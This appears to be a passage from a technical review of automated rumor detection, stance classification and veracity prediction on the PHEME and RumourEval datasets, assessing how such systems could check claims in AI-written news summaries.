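In the Charlie Hebdo threads, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 15.5% of the rumors and 16.8% of the non-rumors, so its flags did not help identify rumors. Rumors made up 22% of all the threads and about 21% of the flagged ones. In the Ferguson threads, it flagged 41.6% of the rumors but only 10.2% of the non-rumors, so a flag raised the chance that a thread was a rumor from 25% to about 57%. An editor could not have known in advance whether the flags would help for a given event.

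Unlike the other model, which missed most rumors, Qwen-Plus found about nine in ten. But it also flagged between 65% and 81% of the non-rumors, so a newsroom using it would doubt most confirmed reports.

Hindsight may be part of why language models struggle to detect unverified claims. Tao and colleagues describe a model that correctly gave the death toll of the Charlie Hebdo attack as 12. When they showed it a tweet that put the toll at 10 and asked if this was a rumor, it answered no, because the attack had really happened. The model missed the wrong number and based its answer on what became known later, not on what had been confirmed when the tweet appeared.

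The Ferguson result fits this explanation, since most of the rumors there were never resolved and the model could not have learned how they ended. The Sydney result fits less well, because DeepSeek-V3 had its second-best detection rate there even though 382 of the 522 rumors proved true. Newer models may well beat these scores, but their training data also covers the events of 2014 and 2015, so this test cannot measure how they would do on breaking news.

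The team's own system did much better. For each path from the original post down to a reply, a language model estimates the probability that the post is a rumor. The system then links the most suspicious replies to an extra point in the graph that stands for "rumor", and a graph network predicts whether the original post should be linked to that point too. Its accuracy ranged from 83% for Sydney to 92% for Charlie Hebdo and was above 85% in four of the five events. Always answering "non-rumor" would be 78% accurate on the Charlie Hebdo threads.

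Most of the improvement over plain prompts probably came from the trained graph network. Across all five events, Bi-GCN without a language model found 73.4% of the rumors and wrongly flagged 12.8% of the non-rumors, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. Adding the language model's estimates raised the ratio only to 6.8.

These tests were also easier than real use. Tao and colleagues removed threads without replies and split the rest at random, so the network was trained and tested on different threads about the same shooting. They acknowledge using the standard benchmark setting "rather than a strictly time-grounded early detection protocol". The sequence model of Zubiaga and colleagues had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 on events that were not in its training data, which is probably a better guide to what a newsroom could expect.

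### Why a detector cannot filter out falsehoods

A gate that held back everything flagged by a perfect rumor detector would block more true claims than false ones. In the version of PHEME from Kochkina and colleagues, 1,067 rumor threads proved true and 638 false, so the gate would block five true claims for every three false ones. It would do worse on breaking news, because more than a third of the false threads are about the Prince concert. In the five breaking news events, true rumors outnumber false ones by 1,008 to 393.

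A real detector would do worse. At the sequence model's precision and recall, the gate would hold back about 1,640 of the 5,802 posts about those events. If the model caught true, false and unresolved rumors equally well, the blocked posts would break down roughly like this:

| Blocked posts | Number |
|---|---|
| False rumors | 220 |
| True rumors | 560 |
| Rumors never resolved | 320 |
| Not rumors at all | 550 |

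About 175 false rumors would still get through.

The exact proportions would differ for news summaries. PHEME counts threads, so one popular story can appear hundreds of times. Reputable newsrooms filter out some falsehoods before publishing, so a summarizer that relied on their articles would probably draw on a higher share of true claims. Blocking every unverified claim would then remove even more true ones.

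### Writing "unconfirmed" instead

Zubiaga and colleagues meant their flags to warn people to think twice before sharing a post. A publication gate could use the flags similarly, by making the summarizer write "unconfirmed" and name the source of the claim. In the ferry example, that wording is accurate whether or not the arrest turns out to be real. Readers would get true rumors early and still be warned about false ones.

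The simplest way to detect unverified claims in a news summary may be to look for caveats in the original article. If the reporter wrote "reportedly" or "police have not confirmed", an automated check could test whether the summary keeps the caveat, without any social media data. A rumor detector would help only when the article states an unverified claim as fact, and none of these studies tested that case.

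False alarms do less harm here than they would in a gate that blocks claims, but they still matter. It would be absurd to tell readers about "unconfirmed reports" of a plane crash hours after the airline had confirmed it. With the sequence model, one flag in three would be a mistake of this kind, and with Qwen-Plus many ordinary facts would carry a warning. Readers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A sensible gate would check for an official statement before adding "unconfirmed" and check again later, since the label becomes wrong as soon as the police announce that they have sent the captain home.

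Some claims are too harmful to repeat even with a warning. Zeng and colleagues cite the July 2024 knife attack in Southport, England. Within two hours, posts were falsely calling the attacker a Muslim immigrant, and riots followed. A summary that mentioned "unconfirmed claims" about the attacker's religion would have been accurate but would also have helped spread the rumor. When an unverified claim accuses a person or group, the gate should leave it out until there is good evidence, because readers lose little by waiting.

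## Classifying how people respond to a rumor

After a system finds an unconfirmed claim, it can analyze the replies. A stance classifier labels each post in the thread as support, deny, query or comment, based on what the post contributes to determining whether the rumor is true.

Stance here means a person's response to the rumor, not their feelings about the people or companies in it. Someone who detests the ferry company can still deny that police arrested its captain. The opening post also has a stance. On Twitter it is usually support, but Reddit users often open a thread by asking whether a rumor is true.

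### Why replies might help

*Turing at SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Kochkina, Liakata and Augenstein, 2017) cites four earlier papers that found that false rumors attract more denials than true ones. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) gives counts for the RumourEval 2017 data. Among posts that supported or denied a rumor, the share denying it was 27% for true rumors (110 of 412), 36% for rumors that were never settled and 46% for false rumors (88 of 190).

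Denials were therefore about 1.7 times as common for false rumors as for true ones, so a denial is useful but weak evidence that a rumor is false. Even the false rumors drew more support than denial, so anyone who sided with the majority would have believed them.

Timing is a bigger problem for a publication gate. *Modeling Conversation Structure and Temporal Dynamics for Jointly Predicting Rumor Stance* (Wei, Xu and Mao, 2019) plots the replies to rumors about the Ottawa shooting. Support dominated at first, but denials of the false rumors and questions about those that stayed unverified became more common later. According to *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (Jamialahmadi, Sahebi and colleagues, 2022), users tend to support any rumor while it is unverified, and denials of a false one overtake support only after somebody posts the resolution. Some of the 46% is probably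 people repeating a correction. A gate would not have those replies until the correction was posted, when it could use the correction itself.

### From reply tree to labels

The best-known stance classifier is branchLSTM, which Kochkina and colleagues entered in RumourEval 2017. It labels a thread in four steps:

1. It splits the reply tree into branches. Each branch runs from the opening post down to a reply that nobody answered. If one person denies the captain's arrest and two others answer that denial, there are two branches, and both begin with the arrest claim and the denial. The 325 threads in the 2017 data produced 4,017 branches.
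2. It turns each post into a list of numbers. Every word has 300 numbers, learned from news text so that words with similar uses have similar numbers, and the program averages them over the post. It then adds simpler features, such as the number of negations and swear words, whether there is a question mark or a link, and how closely the post resembles the opening post and the one before it.
3. It passes the posts in a branch, in order, through a long short-term memory network (LSTM). This network carries information forward from earlier posts, so the result for a reply depends on what came before it.
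4. After each post, further layers convert the network's output into a probability for each of the four labels. The post gets the most probable one.

Posts near the top of the tree belong to several branches, so the developers made sure that each counted only once during training.

Averaging the words loses their order. "The captain was drunk, not arrested" and "the captain was arrested, not drunk" have the same average, but only the first denies the arrest. The team also tried a version that processed tweets word by word, but it was slower and no more accurate.

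BranchLSTM won the 2017 stance task with 78.4% accuracy. Eight teams entered, and only four beat the 74% that a program would get by always answering "comment". BranchLSTM labeled all 28 opening posts as support, which was right for 26 of them. But among the 1,021 replies, it found only 36 of the 106 queries and none of the 68 supporting replies or 69 denials. It labeled 796 replies correctly, only 18 more than a program would get by calling every reply a comment.

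### How a good score can hide missing denials

The main cause is that the labels are unbalanced. Of the 5,568 posts in the 2017 data, 3,685 are comments, 1,004 are supports, 464 are queries and only 415 are denials. A program trained on these posts will usually be right if it answers "comment" whenever the wording is unclear.

In *Stance Classification for Rumour Analysis in Twitter*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2018) beat branchLSTM with a simpler classifier that used 17 features, including emotional vocabulary and a post's depth in the thread. Its accuracy was 79.5%, but its F1 score for denials was zero because it never labeled a post as a denial. Of the 71 actual denials, it labeled 68 as comments, two as supports and one as a query.

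The team then repeated the experiment with equal numbers of each label, training on 330 posts per label and testing on 71. Accuracy fell to 59.9%, but the classifier now found 28 of the 71 denials. It also mistook 14 of the 71 comments for denials. Comments are so common in real threads that this error rate would produce many mistakes. At the same rates, the classifier would label about 200 posts in the original test set as denials, and only 28 of them would actually be denials.

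| System, 2017 test | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "comment" | 74.2% | 0.213 | 0 |
| branchLSTM | 78.4% | 0.434 | 0 |
| Pamungkas and colleagues | 79.5% | 0.470 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | 75.1% | 0.499 | 0.194 |

Wei and colleagues used a graph network, the same kind of model as Bi-GCN. Their model is the least accurate of the three trained systems, but it is the only one that would identify any denials for an editor to review.

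Macro-F1 is better than accuracy here, but it can also mislead because it averages over the four labels, so a system can score fairly well while failing almost completely on one. In *Measuring What Counts*, Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020) rescored the competition entries and found that the two 2017 systems with the highest macro-F1 had identified just 1% and 3% of the denials. They recommend the geometric mean of recall, which multiplies the recall for the four labels and takes the fourth root, so a system that misses every denial scores zero.

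The winner in 2019 also depends on the measure. The organizers ranked teams by macro-F1. The macro-F1 scores below come from Gorrell and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Scarton and colleagues.

| System, 2019 test | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Geometric mean of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLCU NLP | 0.619 | 84.1% | 0.571 |
| BUT-FIT | 0.607 | 85.2% | 0.519 |
| eventAI | 0.578 | 73.5% | 0.726 |
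| branchLSTM (baseline) | 0.493 | not reported | not reported |
| Always answers "comment" | 0.223 | 80.8% | 0 |

Only these three of the 22 entries beat branchLSTM. The top two used language models already trained on large amounts of general text. BUT-FIT used Google's BERT, and BLCU NLP used an early version of OpenAI's GPT. For a publication gate, eventAI looks like the best choice because it was much better at recognizing support and denial, although its accuracy was lower than that of a program that always answers "comment".

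### Asking language models for the stance

Later researchers prompted much larger models that had no special training for the task. *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the label definitions, the opening tweet and one reply. On the 2017 test, GPT-3.5 was 62% accurate and GPT-4 58%, so both were less accurate than always answering "comment".

These scores don't prove that the models were worse at finding denials, because the study gives only overall accuracy. A model that mistakes many comments for denials will score badly even if it finds most of the real denials. When the researchers removed the comments and asked for one of the other three labels, GPT-4 reached 77.4%, compared with 39.1% for always answering "query". It could usually tell support, denial and questions apart. Deciding whether a reply took a position at all seems to have been harder.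 The study ranks the 77.4% third among the 2017 entries, but that comparison is unfair because the other teams also had to classify comments.

*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) tested three fairly small open models by prompting them, and they had macro-F1 scores of 0.351 to 0.438 on RumourEval 2019. Two even smaller models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on labeled replies scored 0.501 and 0.539. None of these models matched eventAI.

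The ranking changed on the team's own collection of 7,516 replies in nine languages. Google's Gemma 2, the worst model on RumourEval, came first with a score of 0.527, and its F1 score for denials in English was 0.72. Denials make up 35% of this collection, compared with 7% of RumourEval, partly because every opening post is linked to a claim that fact-checkers had examined. A larger share of denials can make a classifier appear better at finding them.

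Some of the errors reflect real ambiguity. Li and colleagues let annotators give a second-choice label when they were unsure, and Gemma 2's score rose to 0.626 when either choice counted as correct. In the 2017 data, annotators agreed on 81% of opening posts but only 62% of replies.

Newer commercial models have not clearly solved the problem. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a related task, sorting Reddit comments by how they respond to misinformation. Models trained for the task beat prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet also refused five of 900 requests under its usage policy, so a gate would need a fallback for rumors about sensitive subjects.

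Long threads are difficult too. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, GPT-5 averaged 58.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 45.7. Prompting them to reason step by step raised the scores to 60.8 and 54.0. Stronger models released since then may well do better. For now, a newsroom that needs stance labels should probably start with a fine-tuned model and check its results on denials separately.

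### A thread that misleads a classifier

Suppose five people reply to the post about the ferry captain's arrest, and a classifier compares each reply with the opening post, as GPT was prompted to do.

| Reply | What it answers | Correct stance | Plausible wrong or right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, and I'm the harbormaster." | The arrest post | Deny | Support |
| "Not true, the man in the police car was a passenger." | The arrest post | Deny | Deny |
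| "Exactly, I was standing next to him." | The passenger reply | Deny | Support |
| "Rubbish, I saw the handcuffs." | The passenger reply | Support | Deny |
| "He should never sail again." | The arrest post | Comment | Comment |

Three people deny the arrest and one supports it, but the classifier reports two of each. The sarcastic reply begins with a word of agreement, so the classifier counts it as support. The third and fourth replies are about the passenger claim, so their stance toward the arrest is the opposite of what their wording suggests.

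Both problems occur in real threads. One tweet from Ferguson demanded that the Associated Press retract the "lie" that people had shouted "kill the police". BranchLSTM labeled this denial as support. The classifier from Pamungkas and colleagues labeled the reply "I join you in this demand" as a comment, though it also denies the rumor. That classifier also failed to detect the sarcasm in a thread about Hillary Clinton's health, where a user who supported the rumor of her illness wrote "True, after all she can open a pickle jar".

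Human annotators make similar mistakes. Gorrell and colleagues worried that annotators would label "absolutely!" as support even when it was a reply to a denial, so they made Reddit annotators pass a 51-question quiz first. Agreement on denials was still only 63%.

Giving the classifier the whole branch should help it classify replies to replies. It will not always help with sarcasm, which can depend on facts outside the branch, such as that the author is not the harbormaster.

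News summaries add another difficulty because they may make a narrower claim than the original post. If the post says that police arrested the captain for drinking, a reply that he was sober denies the post but not a summary that says only that police arrested him. A gate would have to classify each reply's stance toward the exact sentence to be published.

### When belief is evidence

Even perfect stance labels would record only what people say they believe, and they would miss some of that. *EcoLANG* (2025), a paper on social simulation, uses separate prompts to label the stance and the belief in PHEME replies. "He should never sail again" would be classed as a comment by stance, but its writer clearly believes the arrest happened. Derczynski and colleagues also note that comments often express implicit support. Counting this implicit support as evidence that a rumor is true would be risky,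 though, because people can fail to question a false claim, as Twitter users did when it was claimed that police had shot Michael Brown ten times.

Replies are evidence about an event only if some of the people replying know something about it. Suppose that everyone who takes a side on the arrest has only read the post, and that 80% support the claim and 20% deny it whether or not the arrest happened. Their replies are then no evidence of whether it happened, however many there are.

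Now suppose one in ten of them was on the quay and reports correctly. If the arrest happened, the chance that a given reply denies it is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If it did not happen, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. A denial is about 1.6 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, which is close to the 1.7 in the RumourEval data.

Ten denials would then multiply the odds that the claim is false by about 80, if they were independent. If nine of them had copied the first, all ten would be no stronger evidence than one. People in a thread can see one another's posts, and some may be posting in bad faith, so a gate that simply multiplied the odds for each post would be far too confident.

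The stance label also doesn't show which replies contain knowledge. After the Ottawa shooting, a tweet with a photo said that soldiers were back guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. One user replied that it was apparently a hoax, another that the photo dated from that morning, before the shooting, and a third that they didn't believe soldiers were there. The dataset labels all three replies "deny", but only the second offers a fact that an editor could check. A fourth user had contacted somebody who would know, and the dataset labels that reply "comment".

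A gate would make better use of these threads by looking for claims to check than by counting how many replies support or deny the rumor. In the ferry example, it could pass on the claim that the man in the police car was a passenger, which an editor could then check with the police.

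## Predicting from a conversation whether a rumor is true

Most researchers have used replies to judge whether a rumor is true, not to find leads for an editor. Their systems turn the opening post and its replies into numbers, score each of the labels true, false and unverified, and choose the highest-scoring one. The systems differ mainly in what they extract from the replies. The simplest use little more than the shares of people who agree, disagree or ask questions.

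### Counting the replies

Enayet and El-Beltagy (2017), in *NileTMRG at SemEval-2017 Task 8*, describe the system that came first in the 2017 veracity competition. It is a linear classifier, which multiplies each fact about a thread by a weight and adds up the results:

score for a label = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Training sets a separate group of weights for each label. The features are:

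- the words of the opening post, in no particular order
- whether the post contains a link
- whether it contains a hashtag
- the shares of replies that support, deny and query the rumor

If false rumors in the training data attracted more denials, the share of denials gets a positive weight for "false".

In the ferry thread with five replies, three people deny the captain's arrest and one supports it, so the correct shares are 60% and 20%. The stance classifier that misread the sarcasm reported two of each. NileTMRG would therefore receive 40% and 40%, and it could not correct the mistake because it does not take the replies' text as input. Percentages also don't show how many replies there were, so one denial in a thread with a single reply counts the same as 50 denials out of 50.

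Enayet and El-Beltagy tried adding details about the user, such as follower count and account age. None improved the verdicts, and they concluded that a user's identity had little effect on a rumor's credibility in this data. That would surprise a journalist, who would trust a report from the coastguard over one from a stranger. The study had only 297 training threads, which may have been too few to detect a benefit.

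NileTMRG labeled 15 of the 28 test rumors correctly in the competition, a score of 0.536. Kochkina and colleagues later rebuilt it with stance labels from their own branchLSTM, and this version labeled 16 correctly. The shares of supporting and denying replies probably didn't help much. In the competition, branchLSTM had not correctly identified any supporting or denying replies, so if it performed the same way in the rebuilt system, only the share of queries could have been informative.

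### Training one network on three tasks

NileTMRG classifies stance before veracity, so errors in stance carry over to veracity. The 2018 model from Kochkina and colleagues learns rumor detection, stance and veracity together.

Like branchLSTM, the multi-task model splits a thread into branches and passes the posts of each branch through an LSTM in order. All three tasks share this LSTM, but each also has its own layers after it. The stance layers label every post, while the detection and veracity layers produce a label only at the end of the branch, because their labels apply to the whole thread. The model then decides whether the rumor is true, false or unverified by majority vote, with one vote per branch. As a result, a branch of jokes about the captain counts as much as the branch in which a witness identifies the man in the police car.

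During training, the loss measures how wrong the network is. For a single task it is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The total is a sum over the tasks:

L = m_S × L_S + m_D × L_D + m_V × L_V

S, D and V stand for stance, detection and veracity. Each m is 1 if the training example has a label for that task and 0 otherwise, so a task without a label adds nothing to the loss.

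This matters because the tasks have very different amounts of labeled data. All 5,802 threads about the five largest PHEME events are labeled as rumor or non-rumor, but only the 1,972 rumors have a veracity label, and only about 300 threads in the whole collection have stance labels. A confirmed report that the ferry ran aground is a non-rumor, so it has no veracity label, but it can still improve the shared LSTM through the detection task.

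Sharing layers also makes it harder for the network to rely on memorized details. A network trained only on veracity can reduce its loss by learning that threads about Ferguson are usually unverified, which is useless for the next event. That shortcut doesn't help predict stance, so the LSTM also has to represent how posts respond to one another. Once trained, the network can apply what it learned about stance to threads that have no stance labels.

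Extra tasks do not always help. Kochkina and colleagues cite earlier work in which only some combinations of tasks improved performance on the main one. In their own experiments, both stance classification and rumor detection helped.

### Results on unseen events

The team trained on four of the five largest events, tested on the fifth and repeated this until every event had been the test.

| System | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
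|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 0.226 | 0.511 |
| Rebuilt NileTMRG | 0.339 | 0.438 |
| Veracity only | 0.336 | 0.454 |
| Veracity and detection | 0.373 | 0.410 |
| Veracity and stance | 0.376 | 0.441 |
| All three tasks | 0.396 | 0.492 |

The three-task model had the best macro-F1, but it labeled about 970 of the 1,972 rumors correctly. A program that always answered "true" would have labeled 1,008 correctly, though it would never identify a false or unverified rumor.

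Even so, 0.226 is easy to beat, since a program that picked one of the three labels at random would score about 0.32 on this mix of rumors. The veracity-only model barely beats that, and the three-task model beats it by less than 0.08. The three-task model's score may also be slightly too high, because the team used the Charlie Hebdo threads to choose the model's settings and then included them in the results.

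On all nine PHEME events, the three-task model's macro-F1 and accuracy were both 0.405, and always answering "true" was again more accurate, at 0.444. The four smaller events each center on a single story, so their labels can differ greatly from those in the training data.

### The false rumors it missed

For a publisher, the most important label is "false". If the system labels a false rumor "true", the gate could publish an accusation against an innocent captain as checked. Readers lose little when a true rumor is labeled "unverified", because the gate only adds a caveat or waits.

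The three-task model did poorly on this label in every event. The last column below gives the approximate score expected from random guessing among the three labels.

| Event | False rumors | F1 for "false" | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 8 of 284 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 86 of 522 | 0.153 | 0.22 |
| Ottawa | 72 of 470 | 0.168 | 0.21 |
| Charlie Hebdo | 116 of 458 | 0.227 | 0.29 |
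| Germanwings | 111 of 238 | 0.358 | 0.39 |

The model scored below random guessing in all five events. Ferguson had only eight false rumors, so the model's failure to identify any of them is weak evidence of how well it works. But Germanwings had 111, and if precision and recall were about equal there, an F1 of 0.358 means the model correctly identified about 40 of them and wrongly labeled about 70 other rumors false.

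Accuracy can hide this failure. The model was most accurate on the Ottawa threads, at 64.5%, mainly because most of those rumors were true and it was good at recognizing true ones. Always answering "true" on those threads would have been 70% accurate.

The extra tasks may have helped most with unverified rumors. Kochkina and colleagues found that their single-task models identified false rumors better than unverified ones, while their multi-task models did the reverse. The multi-task models could still be of some use to a publisher, because a gate that mistakes a false rumor for an unverified one can still add a warning. However, the results don't separate these mistakes from the more dangerous ones, in which the model labeled a false rumor "true".

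People find these labels hard too. The non-expert on the team matched the journalists on only 60–65% of the stories. Automated systems could still do better than this, and the figure isn't directly comparable with the model's accuracy, which counts threads instead of stories. Because only one person was tested, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from inexperience and how much from debatable labels. Still, the result suggests that a newsroom shouldn't rely on untrained staff to correct the model's verdicts.

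### Adding the order and timing of replies

In *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*, Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020) built a model that can take account of how long after a post each reply appears. "Who confirmed this?" is a natural question five minutes after a post about an arrest, but three hours later, when the police have had time to comment, it may be a sign that something is wrong.

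Their model arranges the posts in chronological order and uses attention, a method that lets each post draw information from all the others:

new numbers for post i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × numbers for post j

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for posts that the model rates as more relevant to post i. This weighting suits Twitter because someone who replies to the opening post has often seen the other replies and may be answering them too. To represent timing, the model assigns each post to one of 100 ten-minute intervals and adds a code for that interval to the post's numbers. The last interval also includes everything posted later.

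Using timing improved the scores of all three versions of the model on unseen events by 0.016 to 0.026. The best version scored 0.395, almost the same as the three-task model from two years earlier.

When Khoo and colleagues split the same threads at random, so the training and test threads covered the same events, the best version scored 0.774. A newsroom told of a veracity score near 0.8 should therefore ask how the developers split their data.

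Wei and colleagues modeled the order of replies instead of their exact times. Their graph network estimates the stance of each post, and a second network then processes the posts in chronological order, using their content and estimated stances. In one of their examples, replies to a false rumor move from support to questions and then to denials, and the system correctly labeled the rumor false.

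On the nine PHEME events, the full system had a macro-F1 of 0.333. It scored 0.299 without the stance information and 0.288 without the network that follows the order of posts, so both parts seem useful. But the team compared the system with the 2018 model that learned two tasks, which had scored 0.318, rather than with the three-task version, because their own system did not use detection labels.

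| System | Events | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-task model, 2018 | Five | 0.396 |
| Khoo and colleagues, 2020 | Five | 0.395 |
| VRoC | Five | 0.484 |
| Three-task model, 2018 | Nine | 0.405 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2019 | Nine | 0.333 |

*PHEMEPlus* (2022), which added news evidence to the PHEME rumors, reports that VRoC was the best model on this test at the time. *VRoC* (2021) describes a model that classifies rumors from their text. The model uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, and it learns rumor detection, tracking, stance and veracity together. *PHEMEPlus* also reports that a rumor's writing style gives some indication of whether it is true, and that models trained on PHEME often perform poorly on the false and unverified labels.

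Any reliance on style is a problem for checking AI news summaries, because a summarizer rewrites an excited post in the same calm prose as a police statement. A model that depends on the original wording would have to work from the post rather than the summary.

### Learning which replies matter

Labeling stance takes a lot of work because someone has to read every reply. In *A Weakly Supervised Propagation Model for Rumor Verification and Stance Detection*, Yang and Lin (2022) tried to train a system without stance labels. Developers call this weak supervision because the training labels describe the whole thread but not the individual posts.

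The system has 16 small classifiers, one for each combination of four veracity labels (including non-rumor) and four stances. The classifier for "false" and "deny", for example, estimates the probability that each post is a denial. It combines these estimates along the reply tree, giving more weight to posts that seem relevant to the claim, and uses the result to predict whether the rumor is false. It is trained only on whether that prediction was right, and is meant to learn to recognize denials because they help it identify false rumors. A final layer sets the weight of each classifier.

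The version trained on PHEME had a macro-F1 of 0.741 on 297 RumourEval threads and an F1 of 0.672 for false rumors. These scores are much better than the earlier results, but this was not a leave-one-event-out test. RumourEval took those 297 threads from PHEME, so the system had already trained on the same events and possibly the same threads. A version trained on Twitter15, a separate collection of Twitter rumors, scored 0.730, so overlap with PHEME probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

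The system was much worse at identifying denials, which were supposed to help explain its verdicts, with an F1 of 0.175 on the same threads. The classifiers evidently found patterns that help predict whether a rumor is true, but many of these patterns were not denials. An editor therefore couldn't rely on the replies the system marked as denials to see why it had labeled a rumor false.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

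A language model can take the conversation as text and predict whether the rumor is true. *Reinforcement Tuning for Detecting Stances and Debunking Rumors Jointly* (2024) describes a system in which a language model labels the stance of each reply and another program selects posts. A language model then receives the claim, the selected posts and their stances, labels the claim true, false, unverified or non-rumor, and gives a short reason.

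Selecting posts could keep a useful reply from getting lost among dozens of jokes. The language model's reason for its verdict could also help an editor, especially if it mentions that a witness identified the man in the police car as a passenger. But the model can write an equally fluent reason for a wrong verdict, so the editor would still need to check the reply.

*Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* also tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could judge the 28 test rumors from 2017, but gave the models only the opening tweet. When limited to choosing between true and false, GPT-4 scored 0.714, above the published baseline of 0.571.

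GPT-4's score of 0.714 against a baseline of 0.571 is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "false" would probably have scored just as well. Derczynski and colleagues report that the test set has 8 true, 12 false and 8 unverified rumors. No constant answer could match more than 12 of those labels, yet a baseline of 0.571 means 16 correct out of 28. The baseline probably always answered "true" and got credit for all 8 unverified rumors as well as the 8 true ones. Under the same scoring, always answering "false" would get 20 out of 28, or 0.714.

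When "unverified" was one of the choices, GPT-4 scored 0.429 at best, while GPT-3.5 reached 0.679. With 28 rumors, each answer changes the score by almost four percentage points, so these differences are not very reliable. The prompt also encouraged the use of information from beyond the tweet, so a correct verdict could come from prior knowledge of how the story ended.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

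The newest PHEME test with unseen events appears to be in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (Gupta, Gorle and colleagues, October 2026). The test used 563 threads that had at least 15 replies and a label of true or false. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, labeled the first 15 replies for stance, emotion and other features. A simpler classifier then used these features to predict whether the rumor was true.

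The team reported ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen true rumor a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best features from the content of the replies gave 0.538, so the classifier ranked about 54 of every 100 pairs correctly. Adding Qwen's judgments of whether each reply was accurate raised the ROC-AUC to 0.562.

A classifier that used only how quickly people replied and to whom scored 0.539, so labeling what they said gave no advantage. Combining all 1,217 features, without the accuracy judgments, lowered the score to 0.492. That may be because there were more than twice as many features as threads, which makes it easy to learn patterns that don't carry over to another event.

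Gupta and colleagues also show how convincing such patterns can look. When they selected ten features and fitted them to all 563 threads at once, the average scores of true and false rumors were 0.83 standard deviations apart, which is large by the usual rule of thumb. They present this as a description of the data, not a test. They propose using the replies to help human reviewers instead of issuing verdicts automatically.

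These results leave open whether replies would help a stronger model. Nobody had checked Qwen's labels against human ones, and the final classifier received only summary statistics, so it could not use the arguments in the replies or a checkable fact in any one of them.

Two other studies from 2026 used language models on PHEME for different tasks. Tao and colleagues separated rumors from non-rumors. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) judged claims using news articles instead of replies and left out unverified claims.

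Nobody appears to have published leave-one-event-out veracity results for the most capable current models. They may well do much better than the systems above, particularly at sarcasm and at replies to other replies. But PHEME isn't a reliable test of this, because a model may remember the events in it even when researchers leave them out of the training threads. A fair test would need conversations from after the model's training ended, with labels that journalists added once the facts were known.

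### From a thread to a sentence in a summary

All these systems label threads, but a publication gate has to assess sentences. It would first have to find the threads that discuss a sentence's claim, and those threads might get different labels. Taking a majority vote would be risky if many of the threads repeated the same original post.

Many claims in a summary will have no reply thread. Some posts in Khoo and colleagues' other Twitter collections had no replies either, so they changed the labels of those posts to "unverified" in the training data, reasoning that the model had no reactions to learn from. A gate could also default to "unverified", but only for claims without an official source. Otherwise it would label the ferry's grounding unverified just because nobody had replied to the coastguard.

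When a thread exists, a "false" verdict could be a reason to send the sentence to an editor. A "true" verdict should not be enough to publish it, because these systems often fail to recognize false rumors in new events. The gate could also ignore verdicts with high uncertainty. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) explores this approach on unseen PHEME events.

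## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A system can also reach a verdict by reading documents, such as news reports, police statements and official statistics. Researchers call this evidence-based verification or automated fact-checking. The method starts from a claim rather than a thread, so a publication gate could apply it to any sentence in a summary, even one nobody has discussed online.

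### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a summary of the ferry accident contains the sentence "He was arrested for drinking." The system first has to rewrite the sentence to make sense on its own, adding the name of the ferry, the port and the date. Otherwise a search might find another captain's arrest. The sentence also contains two claims, that police arrested the captain and that drinking was the reason, and the evidence may support only the first.

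The next step is claim matching, where the system looks for an existing fact check of the same claim. It usually turns each claim into a list of numbers and finds the fact-checked claims with the closest numbers. Similar wording isn't enough, since "police arrested the captain" and "police never arrested the captain" differ by one word but contradict each other. The system can reuse the verdict if the two claims really match and nothing relevant has changed since the fact check.

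For a new claim, the system has to search for evidence. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, describe a simple design that won a fact-checking competition that year. It cuts web pages into passages of up to 2,048 characters and finds the 40 that are most similar to the claim. From these it picks ten, one at a time, using a rule that rewards relevance and penalizes repetition:

score = 0.75 × similarity to the claim − 0.25 × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

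A language model reads the ten passages with some of the surrounding text. It writes up to ten questions that would help settle the claim, such as "Have the police commented?", and answers each from a named source. It then rates each of four verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence) from 1 to 5, and the one with the highest rating becomes the final verdict.

Other systems judge separately whether each document supports or refutes the claim, then combine the judgments. A simple vote would work poorly, because four articles from nine o'clock that repeat the arrest claim would outvote the midnight statement in which police clear the captain. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that every team in their competition gave the model all the evidence at once. The model can then detect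 that one document corrects another, but an editor may find it harder to see which document determined the verdict.

### What "not enough evidence" should mean

*OpenFC* (2026) describes a system that searches the open web and labels a claim "not enough information" in three situations: the claim is too vague, the search finds no reliable evidence, or the evidence is too indirect. A publisher should respond differently to each. A vague sentence needs rewriting, and a failed search is a reason to search again. If a thorough search finds only pages that repeat the claim, the gate should call it unconfirmed and name its source, or leave it out if it accuses somebody. The gate should not publish the claim as fact or tell readers that it is false in any of these cases.

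*OpenFC* has a separate label for claims on which credible sources disagree. In those cases, a summary should give both versions, such as two death tolls with the agency that reported each.

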